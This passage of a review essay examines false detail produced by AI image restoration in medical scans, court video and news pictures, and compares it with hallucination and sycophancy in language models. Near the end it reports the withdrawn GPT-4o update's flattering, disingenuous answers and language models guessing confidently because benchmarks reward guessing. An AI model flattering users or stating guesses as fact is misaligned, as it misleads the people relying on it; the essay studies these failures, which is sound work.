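| CT, SR-WGAN | 36.1 | 7.5% |
| MRI, full data, direct conversion | 30.5 | 1.0% |
| MRI, half the data, direct conversion | 29.2 | 11.2% |
| MRI, a third of the data, direct conversion | 27.7 | 30.6% |
| MRI, a third of the data, U-Net | 28.2 | 21.9% |
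| MRI, a third of the data, hand-written prior | 28.1 | 21.4% |

SR-WGAN beat SRGAN by 2.3 dB in PSNR but had more patches flagged as possible hallucinations. The same reversal occurred on CT images with a familiar texture, where the flag rates were 4.2% for SR-WGAN and 3.7% for SRGAN. The researchers acknowledge that SR-WGAN may hallucinate more, or that more of its flags may be false.

The paper calls these figures hallucination rates, but they combine lost, distorted and invented detail. Bicubic enlargement invents no anatomy, yet it had six times as many flagged patches as SRGAN because sFRC also responds to blur. By the same measure, the U-Net did better than direct conversion of the same data, with 43 of 196 patches flagged instead of 60, but no better than the hand-written prior, which had 42.

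The team reviewed the flagged MRI patches with a medical officer's help and found anomalies in most of them. One U-Net image looked clean as a whole but had a missing sulcus and thickened grey matter. In one CT image, SRGAN made fat look like air. Radiologists watch for even small amounts of air in unexpected places, so this error could mislead them.

Nobody has measured how many hallucinations sFRC misses or how many of its flags are wrong, although the paper shows examples of both. The number of flags also depends heavily on the settings. In a third test, on CT images reconstructed from only 36 viewing angles, sFRC flagged nothing at a limit of 0.33. With a limit of 0.50 and smaller patches, it flagged several regions, and a medical officer confirmed errors there, including altered bowel and lost boundaries between muscles. A developer can use sFRC to test a model before release, but a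 hospital that has only the fast scan cannot use it to check that scan, because sFRC needs a reference.

### Provoking hallucinations with tiny changes

Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, deliberately caused false structures to appear. They took a finished reconstruction, drew a short white line in its centre and made this their target. They then searched for a small change $\delta$ to the scan data that would lead the network to draw the line itself:

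$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{\|m \odot (F(z+\delta) - t)\|^2}{\|m\|_1} + \frac{\|(1-m) \odot (F(z+\delta) - F(z))\|^2}{\|1-m\|_1}.$$

Here $z$ is the original scan data, $F$ is the reconstruction network and $t$ is the target image. The mask $m$ is 1 in the region of the line and 0 elsewhere, and dividing by its size gives the average error per pixel. The first term is therefore small when the line appears in the reconstruction, and the second is small when the rest of the image is unchanged. A strict limit on each value of $\delta$ kept the change invisible.

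Buğday and colleagues tested a U-Net and a variational network (VarNet), which repeatedly corrects its image against the data, on fastMRI brain and knee scans. For the U-Net on brain scans, images converted directly from the original and altered data were practically identical (PSNR 61.7 dB), but the network's outputs for the same data differed much more (PSNR 26.0 dB, SSIM 0.68). VarNet's outputs changed much less on brain scans (41.7 dB, 0.98), though they changed more on knee scans (31.7 dB, 0.93) than on brain scans. The researchers found that distortions often spread well beyond the line, changing the shape of a knee joint or adding what looked like sulci. They identified these structures themselves and do not report a reading by radiologists.

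They also tried to detect the false structures without a full scan. They compared each network output with a reconstruction by total variation, a classical method with a hand-written prior, expecting hallucinations to increase the difference. The PSNR, SSIM and normalized error scores for altered and unaltered data overlapped almost completely, so a hospital could not have relied on these metrics to identify the affected scans.

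Buğday and colleagues also conclude that ordinary noise could easily cause such hallucinations, but their experiment does not test this. Their search took 150 rounds of optimization with full access to the network, and random noise does not tend to follow the same direction. The result shows that harmful changes exist close to real data, but not how often they occur in patients' scans.

### Clinical studies with little or no measured loss

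Tests designed to expose failures are only part of the evidence. In clinical use, faster scans reduce discomfort and give patients less time to move and blur the image. Many studies also found that radiologists could read these scans as well as conventional ones. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* (Ursprung, Agrotis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies of learned reconstruction. In the studies that accelerated T2-weighted scans, the main images of prostate anatomy, scan time fell to between 13% and 64% of the conventional time.

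Thirteen studies compared scores on PI-RADS, the five-point scale radiologists use to rate suspicion of prostate cancer. Most found good to excellent agreement between images from conventional and learned reconstruction, or no significant difference. In Oerther and colleagues' study of 77 men, a shortened protocol with learned reconstruction took 3 minutes 28 seconds, compared with 25 minutes 45 seconds for the standard one. Readers agreed more closely on the short protocol, and its diagnostic performance was comparable. Johnson and colleagues simulated cutting scan time from 11 minutes 48 seconds to 3 minutes 12 seconds in 20 people and also found no difference, but the group had few lesions.

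The results were mixed. One study found that readers gave significantly higher suspicion scores when a learned method had reconstructed the diffusion-weighted images, which show how freely water moves through tissue. In another, with a shorter learned protocol, one of two readers had somewhat lower sensitivity or specificity, depending on the cut-off. Evidence on cancer that has grown beyond the prostate was also mixed.

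The review's meta-analysis pools readers' opinions of image quality. On T2-weighted scans, the standardized difference was 0.49 in favour of learned reconstruction, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to 1.39. On diffusion-weighted scans it was 0.67, with an interval from −0.41 to 1.74. Both intervals include zero, and the studies varied widely. Only one study gave enough detail to calculate an effect on diagnostic performance, so Ursprung and colleagues could not pool that outcome. The evidence that learned reconstruction preserves diagnostic performance therefore comes from individual studies, most of them small.

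Small studies can rule out a large loss of accuracy but not a rare hallucination. The median T2-weighted study had 46 participants. Even if all 46 had a lesion and every lesion stayed visible, the result would be compatible with a method that erases up to about 6% of lesions. In the studies that checked readings against biopsies, standard MRI had guided the biopsies, so nobody would have biopsied a suspicious area that appeared only on the learned image to find out whether it was real. Ursprung and colleagues therefore call the evidence preliminary.

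The review describes a prospective study by Bischoff and colleagues in which PI-RADS scores changed in 6% of patients. The number of cases scored 3, the equivocal middle of the scale, fell by 78% to 86% as readers moved them up or down. Clearer images may have settled real doubts, but a sharp, plausible image could also make readers more confident than the data justify. Either effect would reduce the number of equivocal scores.

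Radiologists mostly performed similarly on conventional and learned images, but automated detectors did worse on learned images in both studies that tested them, including the one by van Lohuizen and colleagues. Ursprung and colleagues attribute this to the detectors being trained on conventional scans, and suggest adding learned reconstructions to the training data. Some of the loss in the 306-patient test may therefore not occur with radiologists.

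Smoothing can make an image look cleaner, but it can also affect the diagnosis. Ursprung and colleagues warn that over-smoothing in the inner part of the prostate can imitate the "charcoal sign", a smudged appearance that suggests cancer. It can also hide subtle findings near the edge of the gland.

### What researchers and regulators recommend

In *DREAM*, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) make recommendations for nuclear medicine, which includes PET and the related technique SPECT. Their examples include a denoised PET scan with false lesions, and a PET image, generated from an MRI scan, that shows a false pattern of glucose uptake that could suggest Alzheimer's disease. They recommend comparing outputs with reference scans, looking for anomalies across whole datasets, testing clinical tasks with human or computer readers, and training automatic detectors on expert-annotated examples.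 To reduce hallucinations, they suggest more varied training data, anatomical constraints on the model, and clear limits on which kinds of scan hospitals may use it for.

Under one definition, hallucinations are realistic but false abnormalities or artefacts, while erased lesions are general errors. A model could then erase every lesion and still have a hallucination rate of zero, so anyone who uses this definition needs to count missed lesions separately.

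Xia and colleagues also discuss the hallucination index, which measures the distance between the distribution of an output and that of a reference with matched noise. They consider it promising for PET but note that nobody knows what value would be clinically unacceptable. The MRI test of sFRC gives another reason for caution. The index relies on the Hellinger distance, for which lower values are meant to be better. In that test, the distance was lower for the U-Net with a third of the data (0.230) than for the fully sampled scans (0.264), even though the U-Net images had visible anatomical errors.

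*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as a plausible error that either affects the task at hand or is harmless to it. The paper comes from researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices. They recommend judging a device by how well people or algorithms perform diagnostic tasks with its images, using datasets with disease labels from patient follow-up. They also recommend testing on several tasks, because an image that makes one easier can make another harder.

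Granstedt and colleagues' definition depends partly on whether a clinician is likely to catch the error. In an invented example, a conventional method makes 10 serious errors in 1,000 scans and clinicians catch nine, so one gets through. A learned method makes only four in the same number of scans, but clinicians catch one, so three get through. This illustrates their argument that a device with fewer serious errors can still lead to worse outcomes for patients.

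Some technical remedies forbid the network to change the measured part of the image. This keeps the image consistent with the data, but the network can still invent details in the unmeasured part, the null component. Adding noise during training makes a network more stable but somewhat reduces its performance. Stability doesn't fully solve the problem either. Iagaru and colleagues proved that some false transfer of small details is unavoidable when noise barely changes a model's output.

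The two papers by FDA staff are research, and the one on sFRC carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the agency's policy. In *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, Alshahrani and Behzad (2026) discuss two FDA guidance documents, a January 2025 draft on device software that uses AI and a final version from December 2024 on plans for changing such software after authorization. They interpret the documents as requiring manufacturers to manage hallucination throughout a device's life. On that interpretation, a manufacturer that later tuned a reconstruction model on radiologists' ratings would have to check it for hallucinations again.

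### From image-quality targets to radiologists' preferences

Preference tuning would replace a target such as SSIM with radiologists' choices, or with a model of them. This could help because radiologists can give a small false vessel more weight than SSIM does. In the fastMRI challenge, readers had the full scan for comparison, so they could recognize false anatomy even when it looked natural. Radiologists who rated only the reconstruction from the faster scan would have little basis for rejecting a realistic sulcus that the patient does not have.

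If tuning on such ratings mainly removed obvious errors, there would be fewer errors in total, but clinicians would catch a smaller share of those that remained. The argument of Granstedt and colleagues implies that patients would not necessarily be worse off, but that the total number of errors alone could not show whether they were.

Rewarding clean-looking tissue could also erase faint but real lesions, just as rewarding plain skin erased real scars. A developer could reward reconstructions in which an automatic detector finds the lesions that experts have confirmed. That would favour diagnostic content over appearance, but the model might learn to draw whatever pattern triggers the detector, even in scans of healthy patients. To find out whether tuning adds or erases lesions, researchers would have to run the model before and after tuning on scans from patients with known outcomes and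 count the two kinds of error separately. The lesions would have to be identified by readers or a detector that had no part in the reward.

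## Forensic and news images: enhanced pictures treated as evidence

Researchers can check a reconstructed scan against a full scan of the same patient, but investigators seldom have such a reference because a blurred recording is often the only record of what happened. Since 2024, a US court has kept an AI-enhanced video out of a murder trial, and people have widely shared altered pictures of suspects, an officer and a shooting victim as if they were clearer photographs. These cases show that pleasing false detail can do harm. They do not show that preference tuning caused it, because reports of the cases contain little about how developers trained the tools and none mentions preference tuning.

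### The video in State v. Puloka

In 2021, a shooting outside a sports bar in Des Moines, Washington, killed three people and injured three others. The state charged Joshua Puloka with three counts of murder, and he claimed self-defence. A witness had filmed about ten seconds on an iPhone and, according to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*, first shared the clip on Snapchat. The defence wanted to use the video to show Puloka trying to calm the situation before he fired, as CaseBriefsCo's *State v. Puloka* explains.

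The footage had low resolution and heavy motion blur, so the defence hired a videographer to improve it. He had worked with video since 1993 but had no forensic training. He used Topaz Video AI, a commercial program that enlarges and sharpens footage, and then Adobe Premiere Pro. At a hearing, he testified that Topaz had added sharpness, definition and smoother edges. He did not know what videos the developer had trained it on or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were "opaque and proprietary".

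The state called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had appeared in court 300 times over ten years, about half of them for the defence. He testified that the enhanced frames had about 16 times as many pixels as the originals. The software had therefore produced about 15 pixels for every one the camera recorded.

Any method that enlarges an image fourfold in each direction produces 16 times as many pixels, so the pixel count alone does not separate Topaz from accepted methods. Forensic analysts have enlarged images for decades with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic interpolation. Nearest-neighbour copies the closest recorded pixel, and the other two combine nearby pixels using a fixed formula. For instance, linear interpolation always gives 150 halfway between recorded values of 100 and 200, and another analyst can repeat the calculation. A neural network may instead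 place a sharp edge there because similar footage in its training data had one.

Fredericks said that Topaz had added information to the original frames, removed some of what was there, and changed the shapes and colours of objects. It had also removed traces of how the phone had compressed the video. Compressed video stores some frames whole and others as changes from earlier or later frames, and analysts need to know which is which to judge how far they can trust a detail in a single frame. Fredericks could not check this in the enhanced version.

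On March 29, 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video. He applied the test from Frye v. United States (1923), which requires the side offering a novel scientific technique to show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. McCullough held that this community was forensic video analysts, not the video producers who widely use Topaz. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, he found that forensic video analysts had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The defence had offered no appellate decision or publication that approved such evidence.

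McCullough also found that the enhanced video failed Washington's requirement that expert evidence be reliable and helpful. He objected that the software "uses opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown" (quoted in Resch, *When AI Invents the Pixels*). He also thought the risk of misleading the jury and of holding a "trial within a trial" about the software substantially outweighed any value the video had as evidence. The trial went ahead with the original video. The jury convicted Puloka in May 2024, and the court sentenced him to life without parole in June.

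The defence still had video evidence after the court excluded the enhanced version, since a second defence expert could base his testimony on the original. The court based its ruling on acceptance and reliability, not on a measured error rate. Even a very accurate program would have failed the Frye test if forensic analysts had never reviewed it. Neither side tested Topaz on degraded footage with a known original, so the case does not show how often the program invents objects.

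Reproducibility, for its part, does not guarantee accuracy, since a model can put the same false digit on a licence plate every time.

### The developer's advice against forensic use

In *Using Topaz AI for Legal Video Work*, a discussion on the Topaz Labs forum, a company that makes videos for law firms asked whether the program changes footage or "simply" enhances it. The company had processed surveillance video of someone tripping so that viewers could clearly see the object on the ground. Topaz Labs replied that it strongly advised against any forensic or legal use. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* dates the reply to March 2024, the same month as the ruling.

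Other users had seen the program create faces or patterns from hair, grass and gravel, and one had seen it give a refrigerator the texture of skin. Another slightly overstated the problem by warning that when unreadable text becomes readable in the output, every word comes from the training data. Blurred letters can still rule out some readings, as the low-resolution licence plate ruled out most digits, but the word in the output may be only one of several that fit.

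Eric Yang, chief executive of the restoration software company Topaz Labs, repeated the advice in an interview with Cizek in *Detail Versus Fidelity* and extended it to medical images. He described a choice between two kinds of model. One infers small textures from the surrounding pixels and gives less detail but higher fidelity. The other recognizes what the picture shows, such as a man's face, and can change existing texture to look more natural, but the result "might not look exactly like me anymore". This is much the same conflict that the theory of perception and distortion describes.

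Yang said the company trained its models mostly by shrinking its own images and videos and teaching the models to infer the lost detail. This is ordinary supervised training, and he did not mention a preference stage. He also said customers usually accept invented leaves but not altered faces. Jurors looking at a blurred stranger can't reject an altered face the way documentary makers who know their subjects can, because they don't know what the person looks like.

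His recollection of the Washington case differs from the court accounts, in which the defence claimed self-defence and the judge excluded the video. He said the defence had tried to prove "it wasn't the person" and eventually did not use the footage after the company objected.

### Court and forensic guidance since the ruling

Puloka is a trial court ruling, so it does not bind other courts. Resch reports that by late 2025 no appellate court had reversed it and no published US decision had approved generative-AI-enhanced video as trial evidence. Newman (2024) reports in *Court Excludes AI-Enhanced Videos from Trial Evidence* that leaders of the American Bar Association's Litigation Section supported the ruling but expect that courts may eventually accept similar technology as it improves.

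Courts also lack clear guidelines for ordinary video, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Deepfakes and AI in the courtroom* (2025), although more than 80% of US court cases depend on video evidence to some degree. *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (2026) calls for changes to the federal rules of evidence and procedure to cover AI evidence, whether or not the side offering it acknowledges the use of AI.

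Much of the technical guidance comes from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members include US law-enforcement agencies. Fredericks relied on SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2023), which cautions that analysts may struggle to identify and accurately repeat the steps of a machine-learning method. SWGDE's *Current Documents* lists the guide with a newer date, December 2025. Only one title on that list, a 2021 overview of video analysis, mentions artificial intelligence, though guides with more general titles may also cover it.

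Existing rules give lawyers grounds to object to enhanced images. Under the US federal rules, a duplicate of a recording is usually as admissible as the original, but it must accurately reproduce the original. Resch, who writes for defence lawyers, argues that a generative enlargement is a reconstruction, not a duplicate. If so, the side offering it would have to prove that the method is reliable. In support, Resch cites the theorem by Cohen and colleagues as proof that more realistic images necessarily contain more hallucination. That overstates the result, which concerns uncertainty, not the number of false objects.

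Resch also advises lawyers to ask whether an opponent made several versions with different settings, and why they chose the one they offered. Suppose a tool turns a dark smudge into a gun in 10% of runs. If the runs are independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one picture with a gun, and could show a jury only that picture. Choosing outputs this way can favour false content even if nobody has tuned the model.

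### Whether restored faces keep their identity

A face recognition system compares a picture with a database and returns a list of the most similar people. Even the best automated systems can fail on low-quality pictures, as Norman and Farid point out in *An Investigation into the Impact of AI-Powered Image Enhancement*, so police have a reason to sharpen a face before searching for it. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on this use in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing*.

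The guidance includes an example from a surveillance camera. A search with the original image returned the right person's mugshot with a low score. After a generative tool enlarged and deblurred the image, the right person no longer appeared in the results. The tool had changed the shape of the mouth and added detail and colour around the mouth and eyes. NIST warns that enhancement can also give strangers high scores, and that a person's apparent age or racial features in the enhanced image may reflect the training data. NIST gives no error rates, so the example does not show how often this happens. It also knew of no research on how widely investigators use generative tools with face recognition.

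NIST acknowledges that searching with an enhanced face image may bring the right person into the candidate list, but it recommends extreme caution and requires examiners to compare each candidate with the original image. This comparison prevents circular reasoning. The system selects candidates that resemble the enhanced face, so if the enhancement tool invented a narrow mouth, the candidates will tend to have narrow mouths. Their resemblance to the enhanced image then adds no evidence about the person the camera recorded.

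In *Does Deep Learning Based Super Resolution Help Humans With Face Recognition?* (2022), Amped Software, which makes forensic image software, asked more than 130 people to identify celebrities from very small faces. Two neural networks had enlarged some of these faces, and bicubic interpolation had enlarged others. The networks' versions looked better but did not considerably improve accuracy.

The researchers suggest that the networks sometimes replaced distinctive features with more standard ones. One output lost the unusual shape of the actor Tommy Lee Jones's eyes, and people recognized him better from the blurrier version. This resembles the replacement of scars with plain skin. However, the experiment predates the recent work on preference tuning for restoration, and a model that has learned what most faces look like can make an unusual face more ordinary without being rewarded for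 it. Because the participants were recognizing famous people, the result may also differ for an examiner comparing two unfamiliar faces.

Newer methods may do better. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) presents a diffusion method that aims to preserve the features recognition systems use. To show that such a method is safe for police searches, researchers would need to measure, at each level of image damage, how often it puts the right person on the candidate list and how often it adds a convincing stranger. A developer could also reward a model for preserving identity, but only when training it on images of people whose faces are known.

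Topaz plans to let users supply other pictures of a person who appears in old footage. This could make a documentary about a known person more accurate. In a criminal investigation, however, supplying a suspect's photograph could make a blurred face look like the suspect, even if the footage shows someone else.

### Upscaling and chatbot editing

Upscaling adds pixels and detail to a scene that the camera recorded, while a chatbot or general image generator creates a new picture from an existing one and an instruction. The generator may redraw things that were already clear, or show what the camera never recorded, such as a face behind a mask. An upscaled image should look much like the input when shrunk back to the input's size, but an image edited to add a watch or remove a mask may still look different.

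Many of the widely shared pictures from 2025 and 2026 seem to come from chatbots or general image generators, though reporters could not always identify the tool. These pictures are therefore weaker evidence about dedicated restoration models than the Topaz video, but they show what can happen when viewers assume a sharper picture is more accurate.

### Altered pictures of suspects and officers

After someone shot the activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on September 10, 2025, the FBI released grainy photographs of a person of interest. People used AI to "enhance" them, and the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Utah posted one result on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect". FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect* reported that the picture showed a watch absent from the FBI photographs and a distorted flag on the shirt.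 DW's *Fact check* (2025) also found a meaningless symbol on the cap, unnaturally smooth skin and an extra person in the background.

Facebook users shared the post more than 1,000 times. The sheriff's office declined to delete the picture but later added a note that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. After police arrested a suspect and published his mugshot, people compared it with the altered picture. They claimed that the FBI had the wrong man, citing differences in the ears, mouth and facial structure that came from false detail in the altered picture.

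Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, told FOX 13 News that such pictures could waste investigators' time. Witnesses might also stay silent if the person they suspected did not match the most widely shared image. The risk is plausible, but neither report identifies a lead that the FBI lost.

In January 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot Grok to "unmask" him, and the resulting face spread within hours. The digital forensics researcher Hany Farid told NPR that AI enhancement can produce a clear face whose identifying features have no basis in reality (*AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*, 2026). The visible part of the agent's face might rule out some possibilities, but the camera recorded nothing under the mask.

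A false name circulated with the picture, and people directed their anger at two uninvolved men with that name, attacking one man's Facebook page. CP24's *Here's how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* (2026) says the picture contributed to the false identification, but NPR, its source for this, says the origin of the name was unclear. The invented face may have made the accusation more convincing, but the reports do not establish that anyone used it to find the name.

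After a shooting at an Idaho restaurant on August 1, 2026, an X user posted a supposedly enhanced image of the gunman. It received more than 1.4 million views, and the *New York Post* published it. Tuquero (2026), in *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation*, found distorted hands, a wavy wall and forearms that met the weapon unnaturally. The face also did not match a photograph that a law-enforcement source had confirmed to ABC News. Tuquero found a blurrier version on Facebook and Reddit but no credible news report containing it, so it is uncertain whether the picture that people enhanced was authentic.

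### A flattering portrait and a headless agent

Later in January 2026, immigration officers in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse. The television channel MS NOW showed an altered version of his staff portrait, made from a poor-quality photograph of a photograph. According to PetaPixel's *This AI-Enhanced Photo of Alex Pretti Was Aired by Major News Outlets*, the edit broadened his shoulders, tanned his skin, made his nose less prominent and garbled the embroidered text on his clothing. The *Daily Mail* and *International Business Times* used the same picture.

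MS NOW said it had taken the picture from the internet without knowing it had been altered. By then, critics including the podcaster Joe Rogan had accused the channel of making Pretti look more handsome. The edit therefore misrepresented Pretti and also harmed trust in the broadcaster.

Of all these cases, the portrait looks most like the result of a preference reward, because most of its changes made the person's face and body more conventionally attractive. PetaPixel says AI models tend to make people better-looking. But nobody has identified the tool or the instruction it was given, and the same change could come from training data full of flattering portraits. Someone may also have made several versions and shared the most attractive one.

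Other altered images of Pretti's death had more obvious errors. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, examined a sharp picture made from a very blurry video still of Pretti's struggle with the officers. One agent had no head or hands, yet people shared the picture as a clearer view of the event. Raters in an experiment might mark down a false picture for visible errors, but such errors do not always stop it from spreading.

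After the government released a photograph of the gun it said officers had confiscated from Pretti, people used AI tools to try to find the gun in blurred footage. The tools produced sharp images of a weapon that did not match the one in the photograph, according to CP24's report of a CTV News Channel interview with Giancarlo Fiorella of the investigative group Bellingcat. Investigators usually have no such reference to check an enhanced image against.

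### Leads, visual aids and disclosure

Limited use of enhanced images is still defensible. Forensic Focus' *Can AI Be Used for Forensics and Investigations?* separates investigative use, where police look for clues, from evidentiary use in court. A sharpened licence plate might suggest several numbers for police to check against parking records or other cameras. A wrong number would only waste some time, as long as police treat it as a lead and confirm the result independently.

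An enhanced image used only as a lead can still harm an innocent person by bringing police to their door. *Digital Parallel Construction* discusses officers who use enhancement to "see" something that the original does not contain. If they write in a warrant application that they saw it in the footage, a judge may approve a search without knowing that software supplied the detail. Police therefore need to record their use of AI from the start of an investigation, before evidence is prepared for trial.

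Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told KING 5 that AI enhancement could serve as a visual aid in court, like an animation of how an accident might have happened. But jurors can usually recognize an animation, whereas enhanced footage looks like a recording. Resch argues that even a visual aid must fairly and accurately represent what it is presented as showing.

Forensic practice allows some image enhancement. Crime Scene Investigator Network's *Best Practices for Documenting Image Enhancement* traces its use to the 1840s and assumes that examiners preserve the original. Forensic Magazine's *How To* adds that examiners should document every change and use transparent methods that another analyst can repeat. An examiner could follow these rules and keep a version made by a generative model beside the original, but even complete documentation would not make invented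 details accurate.

Disclosure is also inconsistent outside court. For the documentary *Secret Mall Apartment*, Jeremy Workman enlarged 25 hours of footage from 320 by 240 pixels to 4K, about 108 times as many pixels per frame. Cizek notes that Workman did not label the footage or mention the software in the credits. Topaz records the use of AI in the file's metadata, but Yang said that users can easily remove this record and that online platforms often do. A label inside the picture would be harder to remove. NPR went further by publishing the masked agent's original image beside the invented face, so readers could see which part of the face the camera had never recorded.

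## Parallels with sycophancy and hallucination in language models

Several of the altered news pictures seem to have come from chatbots. The language models behind chatbots have two well-studied problems that resemble false detail in restored images: hallucination (producing plausible falsehoods) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The two have different causes, since hallucination begins before preference tuning and sycophancy often grows during it. The language-model studies below do not discuss image restoration, so applying their results to images is an inference.

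### Why language models produce plausible errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They trace such errors to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and show that errors would arise even if the collection contained no false statements.

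Their argument turns a language model into a classifier. The model gives every plausible statement a probability, so one can count a statement as valid if its probability is above a threshold and as an error if it is not. If this classifier often confuses the two, the model must also generate errors:

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \kappa.$$

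The misclassification rate is measured on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, so their ratio is very small for a question about someone's birthday, which has 364 wrong answers. The last term, $\kappa$, compares the total probability that the model and the training text assign to statements above the threshold. Ordinary pretraining tends to make it small.

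A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but facts such as birthdays have no pattern to learn. For such facts, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training can reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference tuning, including DPO, has made language models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

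A restoration model that fills in an unreadable digit on a licence plate is guessing, much like a language model asked for a birthday that its training text doesn't contain. The restoration model can learn to draw a clean 0, as a language model learns to spell, without being able to tell which digit was on the plate. A larger collection of text might include the birthday, but photographs of other plates would not reveal the digit.

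The theorem does not apply to restoration as it stands, because it assumes that the question and answer alone determine whether the answer is valid. In restoration, the same output for the same degraded input is right if the plate showed a 0 and wrong if it showed an 8. Kalai and colleagues note that their definition excludes errors that depend on such hidden context.

### How grading rewards guessing

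The second half of the argument explains why hallucinations persist through later training. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.6 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

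Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns 0. For a model with confidence $c$, the expected score of answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $c$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so the model that is 60% sure expects $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ and does better to admit doubt. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point and guessing is worth 0.2.

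Of the ten popular benchmarks examined in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The paper shows the effect of such grading on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model o4-mini was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75%, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and declined 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, but subtracting one point for each wrong answer would give it a score of −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

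In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and kept an answer only if the model judged its two responses consistent. This check reduced wrong answers but also discarded some right ones, so a developer who ranked models by accuracy would have rejected it. These results show which behaviour a scoring rule favours, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from developers following such rules.

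### Blur as an expression of doubt

A restoration model can also avoid committing itself. When a plate is equally likely to show a 0, a 1 or an 8, a grey smear leaves the digit open, much as "I don't know" leaves a birthday open. Whether a model gains anything from this depends on the score:

| Scoring rule | One of the three digits, drawn sharply at random | Grey smear |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the right digit, 0 otherwise | 0.33 on average | 0 |
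| 1 for the right digit, −1 for a wrong one, 0 for a smear | −0.33 on average | 0 |
| 1 for any sharp digit, 0 for a smear | 1 | 0 |
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | Twice the minimum | The minimum |

When a score counts only correct digits, leaving a digit blurred scores worse than guessing, just as answering "I don't know" does on most language benchmarks. The gap is larger when the score measures only appearance, because a sharp wrong digit then scores as well as the right one. In this respect, a no-reference metric is a worse guide than an accuracy test, which gives no credit for a wrong guess.

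Squared error favours blurry outputs, so image restoration had a standard score that rewarded a way of expressing uncertainty long before anyone tuned models on preferences. A score that penalizes hallucination but never blur can reward outputs that show little detail. GPT-4o gave very blurred outputs high marks for avoiding hallucination. Similarly, a language model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never state a falsehood.

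The method of asking twice can also be used in restoration. Suppose someone draws two independent samples for the plate, keeps the digit if they match and blurs it if they don't. The digit is then right 11% of the time, wrong 22% of the time and blurred otherwise, whereas a single sample is right 33% of the time and wrong 67%. As with the language models, the check removes many errors and some correct answers. But it removes nothing if preference tuning has trained the model to draw the same digit every time.

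Blur also signals uncertainty less clearly than a sentence does. A viewer cannot tell whether a soft patch reflects uncertainty, a weak model or something that was out of focus. In one example from *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformalized Generative Models* (2025), the restoration model wrongly tried to remove blur that belonged in the picture. The paper's method produces a separate mask that marks unreliable regions, and the mask covered this mistake. Such a mask can show uncertainty alongside the image, but a model gets no reward for an accurate mask if only the image is scored.

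Text can also express doubt by leaving something out, and the reader may not notice the gap. According to *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (2026), models that describe pictures mention fewer false objects after preference tuning, partly because they mention fewer objects. When the researchers added objects back to the captions, more than half of the added categories were hallucinated. The longer captions still had 0.05 to 0.24 fewer false objects per picture than those from the untuned models, so omission did not account for the whole improvement. A restoration model cannot leave anything out, because it must give every pixel a value.

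### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy became widely known through an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing on April 28. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that the updated model's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous" and that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the combined effect of this and other changes was to weaken its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the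 model because of the positive user data.

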